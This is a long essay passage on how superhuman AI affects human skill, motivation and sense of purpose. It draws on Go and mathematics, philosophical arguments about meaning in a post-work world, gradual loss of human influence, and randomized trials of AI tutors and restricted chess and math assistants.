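Programmers have used capable AI longer than mathematicians have. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In February 2026 METR reported that between 30 and 50 percent of the developers, whom it was paying $50 an hour, had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. This is better evidence about motivation than a questionnaire on boredom because the developers were choosing among real tasks. But a developer who avoids slow work when a quicker way exists has not necessarily lost interest in programming.

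In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they could now do work outside their speciality. Some worried that their deeper skills were fading because they no longer picked up knowledge while struggling with hard problems, and a few deliberately worked without AI to stay sharp. Some missed writing code, while others realized they had mostly liked what the code let them build.

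These people worked for a company that sells AI, they used weaker models than those of late 2026, and nobody tested their skill without AI. Still, their worry about skill fits the lower quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The split over enjoyment suggests that, in any profession, people who like the process lose more when AI takes it over than people who mainly want the result, even if both are equally good at the job.

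### What carried over from Go

People have reacted to being overtaken in different ways, as they did in Go. Duminil-Copin, like Lee Sedol, mourns losing the chance to discover things, while Buzzard, like Shin Jin-seo, expects to learn from AI. Several people feel both ways.

Engines helped younger Go professionals most, but AI may be harder on younger mathematicians than on older ones. Young mathematicians may also adapt faster. But a senior professor can keep her job even if an AI always proves the theorem first, while young mathematicians still need to get hired, and universities have mostly hired people who proved new theorems.

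So far, AI is also less useful for training mathematicians than for training Go players. A Go engine gives a player feedback on every move. A Lean proof makes it nearly certain that a theorem is true, but a student can't tell from 17 million lines of Lean which idea mattered. Because the strongest models are still inside the labs, mathematicians in late 2026 may be in the same position as Go professionals before Leela Zero let them analyze their own games. If so, their skill could rise once they can question such models about their own proofs, though they still couldn't be the first to solve the problems AI has already solved.

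Competitive Go bans engines during play, which gives professionals a reason to maintain their own skill. Most work also lacks such a rule, and doctors and programmers can use AI on the job. A hospital that banned AI might miss cancers, and a company that did so might lose customers, so neither has much reason to ban it except to train people or prepare for AI failures.

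## Whether human effort keeps its point when machines do better

People who resign themselves believe that their effort no longer achieves or means anything, and they may be right. If an AI is about to cure a disease whatever a researcher does, she is not mistaken to stop looking for the cure. It is less clear whether she should also lose interest in biology, or stop learning what a machine can already tell her, because that depends on what she wanted from the work.

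### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. They then reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope by building a culture around hobbies, art, sport and conversation. Bostrom worries more about "deep redundancy", which would make the effort people put into hobbies unnecessary too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI could edit new skills into their brains. A woman who gave up her job to get fit and learn Italian could do both without exercising or studying.

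In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the squishy parts together. People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he wonders what would give their lives shape if they didn't.

The argument is that a person has a purpose only if a worthwhile outcome requires her own effort. If a machine can bring about the same outcome with less trouble, her effort isn't required, so the outcome gives her no purpose. The weak point is the assumption that the outcome is the same. A clean kitchen is the same whoever cleaned it, but a marathon she ran herself is not the same as one a robot ran for her. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the things people care about depend, like the marathon, on who does them.

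Bostrom is optimistic. He thinks pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning, and he doubts that meaning requires usefulness. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's utopia could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view systematically against its rivals nor says how much pleasure would compensate for how much lost meaning.

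### What automation removes from an achievement

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm make a narrower argument, which concerns work and needs no superintelligence. They argued in 2021 that automation opens "achievement gaps", meaning that people who still have jobs can achieve less in them. Lee Sedol's retirement is their opening example. They judge an achievement by four conditions, which they weigh together:

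| Condition | What it means | What automation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | A more valuable result makes a greater achievement, though a neutral one can count | Often moves people to less valuable tasks |
| The person's contribution | She helped cause the result, and not by luck | Weakens or cuts the link between her work and the result |
| Cost | She gave effort, time or training to it | Lowers the cost, which is usually why firms automate |
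| Voluntariness | She chose to do it | Changes little, since most people already work because they have to |

If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses whatever she could achieve in it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs but now maintain the machine or follow its instructions. They compare maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. Warehouse workers who follow a route planned by an algorithm still work hard, but they have lost the part of the job that called for judgement.

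People who direct machines fare better, but they too lose some responsibility for the results. AlphaGo's programmers built and trained the program, but they did not think of its moves and were often surprised by them. Danaher and Nyholm therefore deny that the programmers were responsible, in any meaningful sense, for particular winning moves. The same reasoning applies to a mathematician who types a conjecture into an AI and gets back a proof.

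Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds the thesis ambiguous between a weak version, on which automation may make achievement gaps appear, and a stronger one. The weak version is hard to deny. But tools have always made some achievements easier, and people have usually responded by attempting harder things. Calculating an orbit by hand no longer earns an astronomer admiration, but astronomers have found plenty of other work. This reply depends on there being harder things that people can do and machines can't, so it gets weaker as AI improves.

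Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies. Employers could offer more autonomy, or leave room for a human touch, as when workers carve their own designs into machine-made furniture. People could take pride in what a team achieves, or look for achievement outside work. Danaher and Nyholm admit that more autonomy may not mean much to someone whose whole job is stapling paper, and that machines may create the same gaps in hobbies.

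### Playing for the sake of the struggle

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that hobbies would survive. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, a player aims at a result that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. She uses only the means that the rules allow, and the rules forbid more efficient ones, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

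By this definition, a better method can't make a game pointless, because players have already turned down better methods. Golfers could always have carried the ball to the hole, and they can turn down a robot that putts perfectly too.

Nguyen argues in *Games and the Art of Agency* that the rules and goals of a game are less arbitrary than they look, because they specify a way of acting for the player to take on. A chess player spends an hour caring about a king and thinking several moves ahead, while a climber attends to balance and grip. Nguyen distinguishes people who play in order to win from people who try to win because they value the struggle. A couple who enjoy a board game together may refuse to read a strategy guide, even though it would help either of them win more often, because it would spoil the struggle.

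If people play for the struggle, they lose nothing when machines play better, unless they use a machine to skip the struggle. Students at the online Go school did this when they glanced at an engine.

Gwen Bradford, whose work Danaher and Nyholm draw on, explains why a struggle might be valuable as well as enjoyable. She defines an achievement as a difficult process in which someone competently causes a result. Difficulty matters because overcoming it exercises the will, and competence matters because it exercises reason. To be competent, a person must understand well enough how her actions bring about the result. For Bradford, a task is difficult if it takes a lot of effort from the person doing it, even if a machine can do it easily. Someone who pastes in an AI's proof without following it meets neither condition, but someone who spends a year proving the same theorem by herself meets both,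 even if an AI proved it long ago.

Danaher and Nyholm accept that difficulty matters, but add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This seems to rule out praise for golfers, since golf is arbitrarily hard. Limiting the rule to tasks whose results someone needs can resolve the conflict. A surgeon who chose to operate with one hand would deserve blame, because her patient needs the operation to go well. Nobody needs the golf ball to go in the hole, so the golfer's self-imposed difficulty harms no one.

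### Curing a disease and settling a conjecture

This also shows where artificial obstacles fail. Suppose a researcher has spent ten years trying to cure the disease that killed her brother, and an AI finds the cure. It would be absurd for her to ignore the AI's answer and keep looking for the cure herself, as a climber ignores a helicopter that could take her to the summit. She wanted patients to get well, and now they will. Delaying the cure to keep her purpose would have worked against the aim that gave her that purpose.

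She may still feel a loss. To understand it, she could ask how she would have felt if a stranger in another laboratory had found the cure. If she would simply have been glad, being useful mattered to her only as a means, and she can look for someone else who needs help. If she would also have been crushed, she wanted to be the person who found it. That wish isn't shameful, but an artificial obstacle can't fulfill it either.

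The case of a mathematician is more mixed when an AI proves a conjecture she is working on. She may want the conjecture settled, in which case she has what she wanted. If she wants to understand why it is true, as Thurston thought mathematicians should, the proof may help her, but she still has to work through it herself. If she likes working on hard problems, she can leave the proof unread. She has lost what she was working for only if she wanted to be first, and she cannot recover that by setting herself a rule.

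Suits imagined a utopia where computers hold all scientific knowledge. A man there wants to do research, so he declines to look up the answers. Suits concluded that the man is playing a game, but did not think a life of games would satisfy everybody. At the end of his book, the main character has a vision of people who learn that their lives consist of games and decide that such lives are not worth living. They start to persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

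People can reasonably give up an aim that a machine has put out of reach, such as being the first to prove a theorem, but they are mistaken if they conclude that their other aims are lost too. This mistake is easy to make because people who do a job for several reasons at once have seldom had to tell those reasons apart.

### Purposes that only a person can fulfil

Bostrom thinks other people can supply purposes that are less artificial than golf. Suppose Ana cares about Ben's happiness, and Ben wants Ana to do something herself. Ana then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom admits that this is a bit "hokey", but says that subtler versions are common. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. Even a good one may disappoint the couple if their friend let an AI write it and put no thought into it. Traditions often depend on human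 participation too, since robots performing a ritual would not keep it alive.

*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tests these answers on people who are increasingly hard to please. A person who wants to make a difference could climb Everest because someone else has pledged to be sad unless she does. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and thinks the best the book offers someone who wants a purpose that nobody invented for her is religious ritual or honouring a dead grandmother's wishes. Neither will satisfy a person who hoped to change the lives of many living strangers. But the reviewer adds that most people don't do that now. They are "just sort of getting by", and many of them would call their lives meaningful.

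The reviewer also doubts that sport would last. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows how strong a given lifter could become. If a computer could predict from her genes and training plan exactly what she would lift in two years, there would be little left to compete over. Chess and Go have not had this problem, because an engine can evaluate a position but can't predict which of two tired players will blunder.

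Climbing raises another problem, because some climbers think a summit counts only if they could have died on the way. *Deep Utopia* briefly mentions places without rescue machines. The reviewer likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen when a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that she has changed her mind. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never quite real, but leaving her there would mean letting her die for the sake of a rule.

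### Minor characters

So far, people have kept their purposes by turning down the machine's help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks a lot depends on what the machine does. In a 2008 essay, he discussed the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years, while superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which never tells them to work it out for themselves.

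Yudkowsky compares the people in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels to the children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The children are supposed to be the heroes, but the lion Aslan defeats the White Witch, and they are "just along for the ride". People in the Culture justify their comfort by helping other civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this can't give their lives a lasting meaning, because any Mind, one of the Culture's superintelligent AIs, could do the work better and almost instantly, and because one day there will be nobody left to rescue.

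He gives several reasons for leaving people more room. Creating superintelligent beings with minds and feelings of their own cannot be undone, and he thinks no small group has the right to do it on behalf of everyone alive. People today have human emotions, including a wish to be needed, so it doesn't help them that future people with a different emotional makeup might be content to live in a Mind's shadow. He also asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and long life with or without such beings above them, and expects many to prefer being without. He would therefore start with an AI that has no experiences, and let people grow more intelligent over time and decide for themselves what to create.

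Some readers of the essay replied that they would happily move to the Culture. One complained that Yudkowsky had stated his intuitions without arguing for them. Another pointed out that some people would choose to become more intelligent much faster than the rest, and everyone else would then be overshadowed by former neighbours.

If an AI could finish a task but holds back so that people have something to do, their work still has a real purpose when failure would harm others. The task may seem like a game of golf, but a golfer who misses a putt harms nobody. If an AI really leaves people to govern themselves, they can govern badly and others will suffer for it. Somebody then has to justify allowing that harm.

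Yudkowsky's view that one should rescue people as fast as possible suggests that AI should leave work to humans only when the results aren't urgent. An AI should cure a disease even if that makes a thousand researchers redundant, because patients can't wait. But an AI laboratory could, without much harm to anyone else, leave a conjecture with no urgent use to mathematicians, provided that its competitors did the same.

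### Being needed and having influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a more practical reason for concern in 2025, arguing that people could gradually lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people: companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines do these jobs, institutions can more easily ignore people's wishes. Changes in one area also make changes in another harder to resist, since a company that no longer needs workers can still lobby a government that no longer needs workers' taxes.

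Oil states are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them, though others dispute how general the pattern is. Norway, an obvious exception, was a well-run democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people who want to keep their influence should secure it while they are still needed.

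Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in their account makes matters worse, whereas in the past people have noticed what a technology was doing to them and organised against it. The criticism is fair, but strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, so opposition may have to come early. Opposition also depends on people believing it can succeed. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Resignation could work the same way if people who expect to lose their influence don't bother to defend it.

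It is tempting to conclude that people should keep their skills up in order to stay influential. The main objection is that being skilled is different from being needed. As a simple illustration, suppose a group of workers produces *w* a day and machines could replace them with output worth *m*, after allowing for what the machines cost. If the workers walk out, their employer loses

*w* − *m* if *w* is greater than *m*, and otherwise nothing.

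If workers produce *w* = 100 a day and the machines that could replace them produce *m* = 20, the employer loses 80 a day during a strike. If *m* rises to 150, the employer loses nothing, even if the workers train until they produce 140. Chess grandmasters are better than ever, but their skill gives them no leverage over anyone who needs a good chess move. People can stay in demand for tasks that machines do better if the machines are scarce or expensive, but then the price of the machines protects them more than their skill does.

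Competence helps people use influence they already have, such as a vote or a seat on a board. A minister who can't follow an AI's budget can only approve or reject it. A hospital whose doctors can still read a scan has more choice about which system to buy, and can keep working if the system fails. These are good reasons for a society to keep enough people skilled, but weak ones for any one person, who bears the whole burden of training and makes almost no difference to the outcome. If the public benefits from skills that the market no longer rewards, somebody will probably have to pay people to maintain them.

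### What psychology could settle

Several of these disagreements depend on facts about people. Yudkowsky assumes that people need to be needed, while Suits and Nguyen think that many would be content with struggle for its own sake. Both views could be right about different people, and researchers could find out how many people fit each one.

One experiment would give mathematics students problems they can solve with a few days' work. The first group would get problems with no known solution. The second would get equally hard problems that an AI had already solved, with the solutions sealed for a month. The third would get the second group's problems with the solutions one click away. The researchers would record how long each group worked and who came back the following week without pay. If the second group gave up sooner than the first, the students cared about being the first to solve a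 problem or about being useful. If only the third group gave up sooner, the cause was the temptation to look, and locking the solutions away would remove it. The researchers could also tell some students that a classmate was waiting for their explanation, to test whether the kind of purpose Bostrom describes still motivates people who know that someone arranged it.

Philosophers who imagine life in a utopia are predicting how they would feel there, and people often make such predictions badly. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected to be much less happy in the years after being denied tenure than people who had been denied it actually were. People may likewise adapt to being outdone by machines better than they expect. But the professors denied tenure could still find work where somebody needed them, and people outdone by machines might not.

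Psychologists can't settle whether a contented life without achievement is a good one. If everyone in the Culture reported being happy, Yudkowsky could still say that they had lost something, just as a person may pity a friend who is happy only because he doesn't know that his wife has left him. Experiments also can't show how long it is worth delaying a discovery so that people can make it themselves. An AI laboratory could survey mathematicians to find out how many want it to leave a conjecture alone, but it would still have to weigh their wishes against those of everyone who would like to know the answer.

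## Trials of assistance that limits or times its help

Chess students who want to improve have good reason to find their own moves, even when an engine could show them better ones. In 2025 Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested whether students would do so when one click would show them the best move. They recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online practice. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

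### A button that reveals the best move

Every student played against a chess engine set to their own level. The platform alerted students when a position held an important opportunity, but didn't reveal the move. After each of these moves, it either confirmed the student's choice or showed the move they had missed, with an explanation. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. The button was the only difference between the groups, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform.

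Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30 percent, while students without it improved by 64 percent. Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They played better during training at first, but the others eventually caught up.

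Poulidis and colleagues measured the gains with test games and quizzes that students did without help. The percentages describe performance on these tests, not chess ratings, so they don't show how many more club games a student would win. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, the gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later. Annoyance at suddenly losing the button could explain part of what Grace Liu and colleagues saw in their fraction experiments, but it probably wouldn't last long enough to explain this gap.

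Students with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games. If gains are proportional to games played, this would have reduced a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent (0.76 × 64), a drop that accounts for less than half of the gap between the groups. So students with the button probably also learned less from each game. Poulidis attributes the loss to help with positions that were hard but manageable for the student. Help with trivial or hopelessly difficult positions did little harm. This finding is less secure than the difference between the groups because students chose when to press the button.

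The number of games students played is also good evidence of their will to practise, because it is a record of what they did. Students in both groups received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses on the same terms, so pay does not explain why one group played less. In surveys, one student said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button," and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding and reduced their sense of accomplishment.

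Skilled players also pressed the button too often. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial were held back less, but even they learned less than they would have without the button. Students understood this drawback, and told the researchers that the button would not help them beat humans later. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that when the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of the students with the button picked one with no tips, the most popular answer. They resemble the student in the earlier example who planned on Sunday to work alone but asked the AI on Monday.

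Because both groups received alerts and feedback, the trial can't show whether these helped. Poulidis and colleagues compared the students with club members who had not taken part, and found that students on the platform improved more, with or without the button. But these students had volunteered, their coaches reminded them to practise, and they played many extra games, so they might have improved as much on an ordinary chess app. Glessmer points out that chess has a clear best move and a clear win, which may make an answer button harder to resist than in other subjects.

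### Hints instead of answers

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and four colleagues had already compared AI that gives answers with AI that gives hints in a trial published in *PNAS* in 2025. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and was set up not to give full answers.

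Both chatbots greatly improved students' work during practice. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, users of the ordinary chatbot still thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and users of the hint version thought they had done significantly better.

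The hint version not only withheld answers but also had correct solutions supplied by the researchers. The ordinary version often made mistakes, so some of its users may have copied wrong methods. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but students would then have even less reason to check its answers. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The hint version's failure to beat ordinary practice therefore doesn't show that better hints would fail too.

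Hints may suit some students better than others. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week trials with 387 high school physics students. In the first trial, which required its 121 students to use the system, AI hints about how to approach a problem raised weak students' scores by 0.67 standard deviations. Students of middling ability who got ordinary answers from a workbook did worse. The strongest students did not improve, and their self-regulated learning, or how far they managed their own studying, fell by 0.48 standard deviations. With so few students, the figures for each ability group could easily be too high or too low. But compulsory hints may well take decisions away from students who were already making them competently.

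### Delays, costs and timing

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites research by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues, who found that students learn mostly when they are stuck, and that a tutor's explanation works best after they get stuck. Confusion can help if the student resolves it, but does harm if it turns into lasting frustration or boredom, so help can come too late as well as too early.

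In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested delayed access to an AI tutor with 334 university students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. One group had only the text, another could also ask the tutor questions throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. Fischer and colleagues expected the third group to do best because it would read first.

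Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.066), so the delay may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

Students who could ask the tutor questions from the start read for almost six minutes before asking any, then asked more often as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues think these students had built up questions that they would have done better to resolve while reading.

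The result is less at odds with the chess trial than it seems, because the Berlin tutor could explain the text but couldn't answer a test that nobody had seen yet, so students had nothing to copy. They also had to stay for the full 25 minutes, so using the tutor could not save them time. By contrast, a chess student who pressed the button skipped the work she had come to practise. A fixed ten-minute wait also tests a cruder idea than VanLehn's, because it does not depend on whether a student is stuck.

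Students who had waited for the tutor enjoyed preparing more than those with only the text, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their enjoyment did not differ reliably from that of students who had the tutor throughout. Both tutor groups were about 0.2 standard deviations more confident about their scores than the text-only group. For the students who had waited, this extra confidence was slightly more than their results justified.

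Raising the cost of each request is another way to discourage people from asking for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for more AI help when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This is fairly good evidence that a cost reduces requests, but weaker evidence that it protects skill, because people who ask for help may be worse at puzzles to begin with.

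Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. The chess trial let the system choose when to help and tested neither of these limits. Letting the system choose also keeps students from asking for help at the wrong time, as the online players Riedl and Bogert studied did when they mostly reviewed their wins.

A system can also choose students' problems instead of limiting their help. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors Via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, combined a chatbot with an algorithm that picked each student's next practice problem, and compared it with a version that set the problems in a fixed order. Both groups could ask the chatbot questions. If better-chosen problems keep students near the limit of their ability, students should have less need for answers, and the system wouldn't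 have to withhold them.

### Tutors in ordinary classes

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors in real classes had very different results. In June, Google DeepMind announced the results of a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the guided learning feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it.

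In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), classes that used Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. Only 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions, and about three quarters contained a question to guide the student. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

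Students who started out stronger gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior ability, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below. Teachers said that students rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini. Novelty may partly explain this enthusiasm. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fryer and colleagues, in which students' interest in language tasks with an AI partner dropped sharply after the first time.

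*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics were assigned to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, during their daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, asked guiding questions and withheld answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software.

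The Khan Academy students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research predicts for the website without an AI tutor. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that keen students use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way."

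Unlike the chess players, who asked for too much help, these students asked for too little. When a tutor withholds the answer, asking saves little work, because the student still has to think and also has to explain her confusion. She is no longer tempted to let the machine do her work, but she also has much less reason to ask. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically. Oreopoulos and colleagues also ran an experiment in one class in which some students had to use an AI tutor after each mistake. The AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

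The third trial had the worst result. In October, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (not the team behind the fraction experiments) reported on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Within the same course, sections with an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections without one, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* reports a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was only borderline significant. The October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, adds that first-generation students seemed to lose more than others.

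Activity on the course website fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing course activities. A student who asks the tutor instead of looking through the lecture notes will show less activity without necessarily working less, but the lower grades make that harmless explanation less likely. However, grades usually include coursework, so they are not a pure measure of unaided skill. With 30 instructors, a few unusual sections could also strongly affect the results.

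Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares the university trial with another study by the same researcher, which gave tentative evidence that a little mathematics practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers. Neither the poor result in Maryland nor the good one in Sierra Leone therefore shows whether tutors work in general.

### Why the results differ

Any of these trials should first be judged against what the students would otherwise have done. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, and the comparison classes got neither the devices nor the new lesson plan. In Tennessee, the comparison students already had remedial lessons and good software. At Maryland, the alternative to the tutor was the rest of the course.

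In Sierra Leone, teachers also decided when students would use the AI and what for. At the two American sites, students mostly decided this themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports the idea that teachers matter. Instructors of 55 science and mathematics classes, with 7,200 students, each designed an AI tool for their own course, and students learned more with these tools. But each instructor built something different, so the trial supports giving teachers control more than any particular tool. Instructors willing to design a tool are also probably keener than most. Fischer and colleagues cite a contrary result, a 2024 study of online Go training by Bao and colleagues in which AI instructors outperformed human ones and removed the gap between male and female students.

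The trials also differ in whether the AI could do the practice for the student. Contractor and Reyes, who found gains from an open chatbot in their blockchain and gene-editing experiment, also compared 13 randomized experiments in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings like the Turkish one, where the AI could solve the exercises, and gains often came from settings where it acted as a coach.

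Students in the trial were free to let the chatbot write their essays, and among those who used it, a third mostly did. Even so, the group with AI wrote clearer and more relevant essays a week later, when nobody had help. However, students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could account for up to a third of their advantage on that test.

Study time may explain more of why AI produces gains in short, supervised sessions but losses over a semester. Contractor and Reyes kept students in a laboratory with little else to do, and the two groups studied for equally long. Students without AI improved by 25.7 percentage points during the session, and AI added 6.7, so students with AI learned about a quarter more per minute. But many students use AI to shorten their studying, and if learning is proportional to time, a student who cuts it by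 more than about a fifth will learn less overall (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79).

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, tested students after only a week.

The trials also measured different things. In the table, a dash means that the main results include no such measure.

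| Design | Skill | Enjoyment | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System chooses when to help: chess clubs | Unaided tests, repeated weeks later | Surveys | Training games completed |
| Hints before answers: Turkish schools | Unaided exam | – | – |
| Hints before answers: physics students | Physics achievement | – | Self-regulated learning, a related measure |
| Ten-minute delay: Berlin | Unaided test the same day | Questionnaire | – |
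| Higher cost of asking: logic puzzles | Unaided puzzles | – | – |
| Teacher-led lessons: Sierra Leone | Test after about eight weeks | Teachers' impressions | – |
| Tutor that withholds answers: Tennessee | School district's tests | – | Practice time and requests for help |
| Tutor added to a course: Maryland | Final grades | – | Activity on the course website |

Only the chess trial directly measured learning, enjoyment and practice, and students with the button learned less, enjoyed training less and practised less. In the Berlin trial, the delay left enjoyment about the same and may have lowered scores. A design that protects skill will therefore not always protect motivation, so both need to be checked.

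### Who should set the limits

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely too heavily on AI may never build the skills they need to use it well. Poulidis advises organisations to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control" over assistance meant for training and to let an algorithm decide when help supports learning.

A teacher can reasonably make that decision for a twelve-year-old, but it is harder to justify making it for an adult, who may just need the answer. A company that delayed every reply by 30 seconds would waste the time of everyone who was not trying to learn. It would also override people who know how they learn best. Fischer and colleagues warn against such paternalistic constraints because their open tutor did at least as well as the restricted one.

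One reply is that adults can set the limits themselves, in advance. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why they might want to. If ignoring AI takes self-control, and exerting self-control is unpleasant, AI can make a person worse off even if she never uses it. An extra option normally can't make her worse off, because she can ignore it without effort.

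The student in the earlier example can illustrate the idea, though the numbers are again invented and the sum is simpler than their model. Trying alone is worth 6 to her today and 5 later, and asking the AI is worth 9.5 today. Suppose that resisting costs her *k* for each unit of immediate value she gives up. With the assistant available,

trying alone = 6 + 5 − *k*(9.5 − 6) = 11 − 3.5*k*.

If *k* is 0.2, trying is worth 10.3 and she tries, but she would have got 11 without the assistant. If *k* is 0.6, trying is worth 8.9, so she asks and gets 9.5. In both cases she would gain by locking the assistant beforehand. But when she has nothing to learn from the problem, the lock would leave her with 6 instead of 9.5. So it makes sense for her to choose limits task by task. A company can't easily do this for her because it doesn't know why she is asking.

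Choosing limits in advance deals with temptation, but people can also be wrong about which limits will help. The Berlin students thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor. Those who had to wait came closest to doing so, yet they learned no more than the students who started using it much earlier. The chess students who wanted no tips would have given up the alerts and explanations as well as the button, although the alerts and explanations may have been useful.

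Research on deadlines suggests that self-imposed limits help, but imperfectly. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch described a course at MIT whose students could choose binding deadlines for three papers. Most chose deadlines earlier than they had to, which shows that they wanted the constraint. But the class got lower grades than one whose teacher had spaced the deadlines evenly. An assistant could suggest a limit that has worked in trials and let the user change it before she starts.

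A limit on AI help also works only if getting around it is harder than doing the work. A student who locks one chatbot can open another in a new tab. But even a weak barrier may help, as cameras did at online Go tournaments.

None of these trials tested limits that people chose in advance. Researchers could ask participants whether they want a lock, then give it to a random half of those who say yes. Comparing the two groups after a few months would show whether people who want limits learn more with them, and whether they still want them.

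## Systems built to play, teach and help at a human level

Designers can change how people play against or work with a superhuman system, instead of limiting when they can use it. They can give people a head start, build a program that plays like a person, or train an assistant to leave people with more to do. The head start is the oldest of these ideas, and its most prominent recent test was Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026.

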